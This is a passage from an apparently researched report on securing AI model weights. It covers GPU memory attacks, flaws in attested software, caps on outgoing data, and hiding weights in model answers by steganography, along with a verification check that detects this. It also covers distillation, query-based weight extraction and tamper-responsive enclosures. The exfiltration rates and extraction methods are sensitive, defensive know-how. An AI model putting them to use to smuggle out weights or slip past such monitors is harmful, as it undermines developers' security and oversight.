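The chip computes the two products separately. Neither x − r nor r alone reveals x, so an attacker who measures one product learns nothing about the prompt. But the chip must do at least twice as many multiplications, and more for functions that are harder to split. Protecting the weights requires splitting W as well. That overhead may be acceptable for a small key-handling circuit, but halving an accelerator's speed would be a far greater slowdown than the few percent that confidential mode usually causes.

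On the A6000, error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. Stronger codes would catch more bit flips but need more storage and bandwidth. A cryptographic authentication code would detect a changed block however many bits had flipped, but couldn't repair it.

Counting corrected errors can warn an administrator of an attack in progress, but Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors and that any user could read it. Reporting a corrected error also lengthened a GPU program's running time from 4.5 to 7.6 milliseconds. This created a side channel through which the attackers could tell when they had flipped a bit, even though the GPU had repaired it.

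Newer defenses that track row activity inside the memory chip address the cause of Rowhammer directly, but they must be built in during manufacturing. Lin and colleagues say that nobody has explored the overhead most of these designs would add on a GPU. The same is true of physical sensors. Knechtel and colleagues suggest building them into a trusted interposer and adding metal shielding in stacked chips, but do not report how many attacks this would catch or how often a sensor would shut down a healthy machine.

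## Authorised software, model outputs and the machine's owner

Even when every chip works as designed, the approved serving software can send weights out of the machine, and a customer can use the model's outputs to build an imitation. The machine's owner may also be the person the developer wants to protect the weights from.

### Flaws in attested software

Suppose the program that serves the 60 GB example model has a command for copying the weights to cloud storage. Engineers need it for backups, but it accepts any destination. An intruder with a stolen password runs the command, and the program sends the weights to the intruder's server. The attestation report is still accurate, because the machine is running the program the model owner approved. A bug that let a customer's request read the program's memory could also leak the weights.

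NVIDIA says its confidential containers, which run each application inside its own CVM, don't protect against flaws in the application. They don't protect network traffic between applications either, so each application must encrypt its own connections.

Approved operations can also be dangerous in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host could arrange small, permitted operations into a way of extracting data. For example, each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Suppose the host can choose the input and read the result, and the matrix W has the rows (4, 7) and (5, 2):

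W × (1, 0) = (4, 5)

W × (0, 1) = (7, 2)

Two ordinary multiplications have revealed all four weights. In normal use, each layer takes its input from the previous layer and passes its result to the next, so the host cannot extract the weights this way.

One remedy is firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations, as in Ascend-CC. Another is to fuse several operations into one GPU program so that the host cannot intervene between them. The developer would then have to verify that no fused program leaks data, alone or in combination with others. Thiergart and colleagues say fusion does not require the chip maker's help but may be more complex to implement.

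Less software means fewer flaws and fewer commands to misuse. NVIDIA's reference design gives each CVM a minimal operating system. For the networks that hold the most sensitive weights, Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code and ban interactive coding environments. The same rule would exclude a remote shell, which lets an administrator type commands into a running machine, because nobody can test and sign those commands in advance.

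They also want two people to approve sensitive operations on weights and keys, and cryptography can enforce this. If one person holds a random number r and the other holds K ⊕ r, neither can work out the key K alone, but together they can. This stops a dishonest employee from acting alone, but two honest reviewers could still approve software with a flaw that neither noticed.

### Limits on outgoing data

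A limit on outgoing data restricts how much an attacker can steal, even through flaws that nobody has found. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than that over the network. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit at the edge of the protected network, where a compromised server can't remove it.

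The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the rate at which the attacker can send them. Modern network cards carry up to 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). At that rate, an attacker could send out the example model's weights in 0.6 seconds.

If the developer inspects outgoing traffic, the attacker may have to hide the weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how much could leave a public text service this way. They assume that each user receives about ten pages, or 30 KB, a day, that the attacker controls up to 200,000 accounts, and that a tenth of the text can carry hidden data:

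30 KB × 200,000 × 0.1 = 0.6 GB per day

The 60 GB would then take 100 days to steal. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, or only about 10% over the whole period. Slowing the theft therefore helps the developer only if someone is looking for it.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect model weights hidden in a model's answers. A separate server reruns the model on the same prompt with the same random seed and measures how likely the model was to produce each token of the answer. An attacker who changes tokens to encode hidden data makes the answer less likely. The check has to tolerate small differences, because rounding on GPUs can make even honest runs diverge. It takes less computing time than generating the answer, since the model can process the tokens of a finished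 text in parallel.

In the paper's test on a 30-billion-parameter model, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry hidden data. For a service that sends 1,000 GB a day, that leaves the attacker at most 5 GB a day. The paper gives the rate of false alarms as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a busy service. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so it needs as much protection as the server it checks.

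| Rate available to the attacker | Situation | Time for 60 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB per second | Fast network card with no limit | 0.6 seconds |
| 1,000 GB per day | All of the traffic in Rinberg and colleagues' example | 1.4 hours |
| 5 GB per day | The same traffic with their check | At least 12 days |
| 0.6 GB per day | Data hidden in text, on Brown and colleagues' assumptions | 100 days |
| 0.1 GB per day | Strict limit on all outgoing data | 600 days |

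These times could be overestimates if the attacker compresses the weights first. Brown and colleagues report compressing a small model's 16-bit weights about 16-fold with little loss, which would correspond to about fourfold for weights already stored at 4 bits.

A strict limit suits a developer's internal use much better than a public service. At 30 KB per person per day, a limit of 0.1 GB a day is enough for about 3,300 people. A service with 100 million users would have to send 3,000 GB of text a day, and the entire example model is only 2% of that size. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and they haven't yet set a figure for the limit. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model at several sites.

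Developers can also reduce how much data needs to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests a more extreme method, in which a weaker model sends ten yes-or-no questions to a stronger one and then writes the answer itself. On school mathematics problems that only the stronger model had solved, the weaker model got 23.3% right with the stronger model's replies and 19.1% right when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement didn't come from the stronger model. The stronger model was also given the correct answer, which it wouldn't have in real use.

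### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can copy some of a model's behaviour without access to the machine's memory. They send the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Memory encryption and attestation can't prevent this, because the service has to give its customers readable answers.

Distillation produces a different model, with its own weights. According to Brown and colleagues, distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the original. Whoever distils a model also has to pay for training, and may fail to copy abilities that their questions didn't cover. Someone who steals the weights gets the original model with all its abilities, and can study its internal workings or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

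In some cases, answers do reveal weights exactly. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 attack on logistic classifiers, which are simple models that turn a weighted sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A customer who sets both inputs to 0 learns b. Setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0 gives w₁ + b, and subtracting b gives w₁. One more query gives w₂. A large language model has many layers between its input and its output, so this method doesn't recover the whole model. But Brown and colleagues also cite a 2024 attack that recovered the exact final layer of a language model using only queries.

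Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against distillation, because a million answers of 500 words each come to only about 3 GB, a twentieth of the example model's size. Per-account limits could slow copying, but someone with many accounts could get around them. Removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers might help more, because it leaves less to learn from.

### The machine's owner as the adversary

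Many companies keep sensitive data on their own premises, and NVIDIA says this often limits them to open-source models or models they build themselves. AI developers are also getting requests to put their most valuable models on customers' machines, including in "sovereign" clouds that stay within a country's legal borders. Help Net Security points out that once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical way to enforce its contract with the customer.

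Hardware-locked weights, which only approved hardware can decrypt, are meant to let a customer use a model without sending prompts to its developer. The developer can withhold the key if the customer breaks their agreement. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is an example of this approach.

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal by Petrie and colleagues, would add physical protection. A sealed enclosure would contain the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor", which would ideally sit between the chip and the outside world. The example model would arrive encrypted for one enclosure, and the guarantee processor would ensure that the weights never left in plaintext. It could also encrypt the weights for other approved devices and enforce rules, such as keeping a misuse filter switched on.

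If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would detect it and the device would erase its secrets. Petrie and Aarne describe a mesh of fine conductors in the wall whose electrical properties change when something cuts it. A battery would keep the sensors running while the machine was unplugged. Erasing the key wouldn't be enough if 60 GB of plaintext weights remained in high-bandwidth memory. Overwriting them at 3 TB/s would take about 20 milliseconds, so the chip would need power for that long.

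The main objection is that the owner has unlimited time and physical access. They can buy several identical machines, practise on some and wait for a better attack. TEE.fail showed how cheap a physical attack can be. An attacker may also get altered firmware past the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment, though chips can defend against this by repeating the check. Petrie and Aarne expect that state attackers can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

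AI chips are also hard to enclose. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure needs openings for air or liquid cooling as well as for fast data cables. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that nobody has tested existing techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips.

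A larger enclosure around a whole server or rack would be easier to build, but someone would eventually have to open it to repair a failed part, unless it contained enough spare accelerators to keep working without repairs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a separate project could deploy FlexHEG in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing machines. Building it into new chips and waiting for those to replace older ones would take about four to eight years.

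### Tamper evidence, inspection and revocation

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it, whereas a tamper-responsive one erases secrets or disables the chip during the attempt. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying how a country has used its AI chips, because it would be difficult to break into many of them without leaving a trace. Tamper evidence protects weights much less well, because an attacker needs to open only one machine to copy the whole model.

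Tamper evidence can still deter a customer with a lot to lose, such as a bank that depends on the developer for future models, but it does little against a government willing to end the relationship once it has the weights.

The seals provide useful evidence only if somebody inspects them. Inspectors could also X-ray components and test them electrically, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend for critical hardware. However, an owner could copy the model in the weeks between two visits. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could frequently send an "all OK" signal and that inspectors could investigate any device that stops sending it. This would reveal a problem sooner, but a network fault could also interrupt the signal. Some customers choose their own infrastructure to avoid outside connections, so they may not accept such a signal.

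Revocation limits what the owner can do with a device that nobody has broken into. FlexHEG could, for example, require an update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. A stolen machine would eventually become useless. But revocation would not protect weights the owner had already extracted.

A customer may also object if a foreign developer can switch off a service the customer depends on. One proposal by Petrie and colleagues would give another state irrevocable access to a model to reduce rivalry. The developer would then have to rely on the enclosure for as long as the weights were worth stealing.

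If the weights leak, a watermark could help identify the source, since a developer could hide a different message in each customer's copy. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in the weights of one layer and recovered it after further training, but they didn't test the watermark against someone trying to remove it.

Together, these measures make it reasonable to supply hardware-locked weights to a commercial customer with a reputation to protect, if the model will soon be out of date. They are not strong enough to protect a developer's most valuable model if it is handed to a hostile state.

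### Private use and monitoring for misuse

Hiding a workload from the machine's operator also hides any misuse. Petrie and Aarne propose letting a network card or another device read a GPU's memory to check how the GPU's owner is using it. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks third-party devices from reading this memory, and Petrie and Aarne say NVIDIA may have to change the mode to allow it.

Operators can still measure power consumption and network traffic from outside, the same signals an attacker can use as side channels. These measurements may help distinguish one type of workload from another, but they wouldn't show whether a user was asking for help with a crime.

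Another method is to take snapshots of memory at random times and store only their hashes in secure hardware. During a later audit, the developer provides the full snapshots, and the auditor checks that they match the hashes. The operator learns nothing before the audit, but the auditor then sees the full snapshots, which could include weights and prompts.

FlexHEG would instead run checks inside the enclosure and release only a signed result. A customer could use a model privately while the device enforced the developer's misuse filter. But if the device reported nothing about individual requests, the customer could keep trying to bypass the filter without the developer noticing. Reporting the number of blocked requests would give the developer some warning while revealing little about what the customer had asked.
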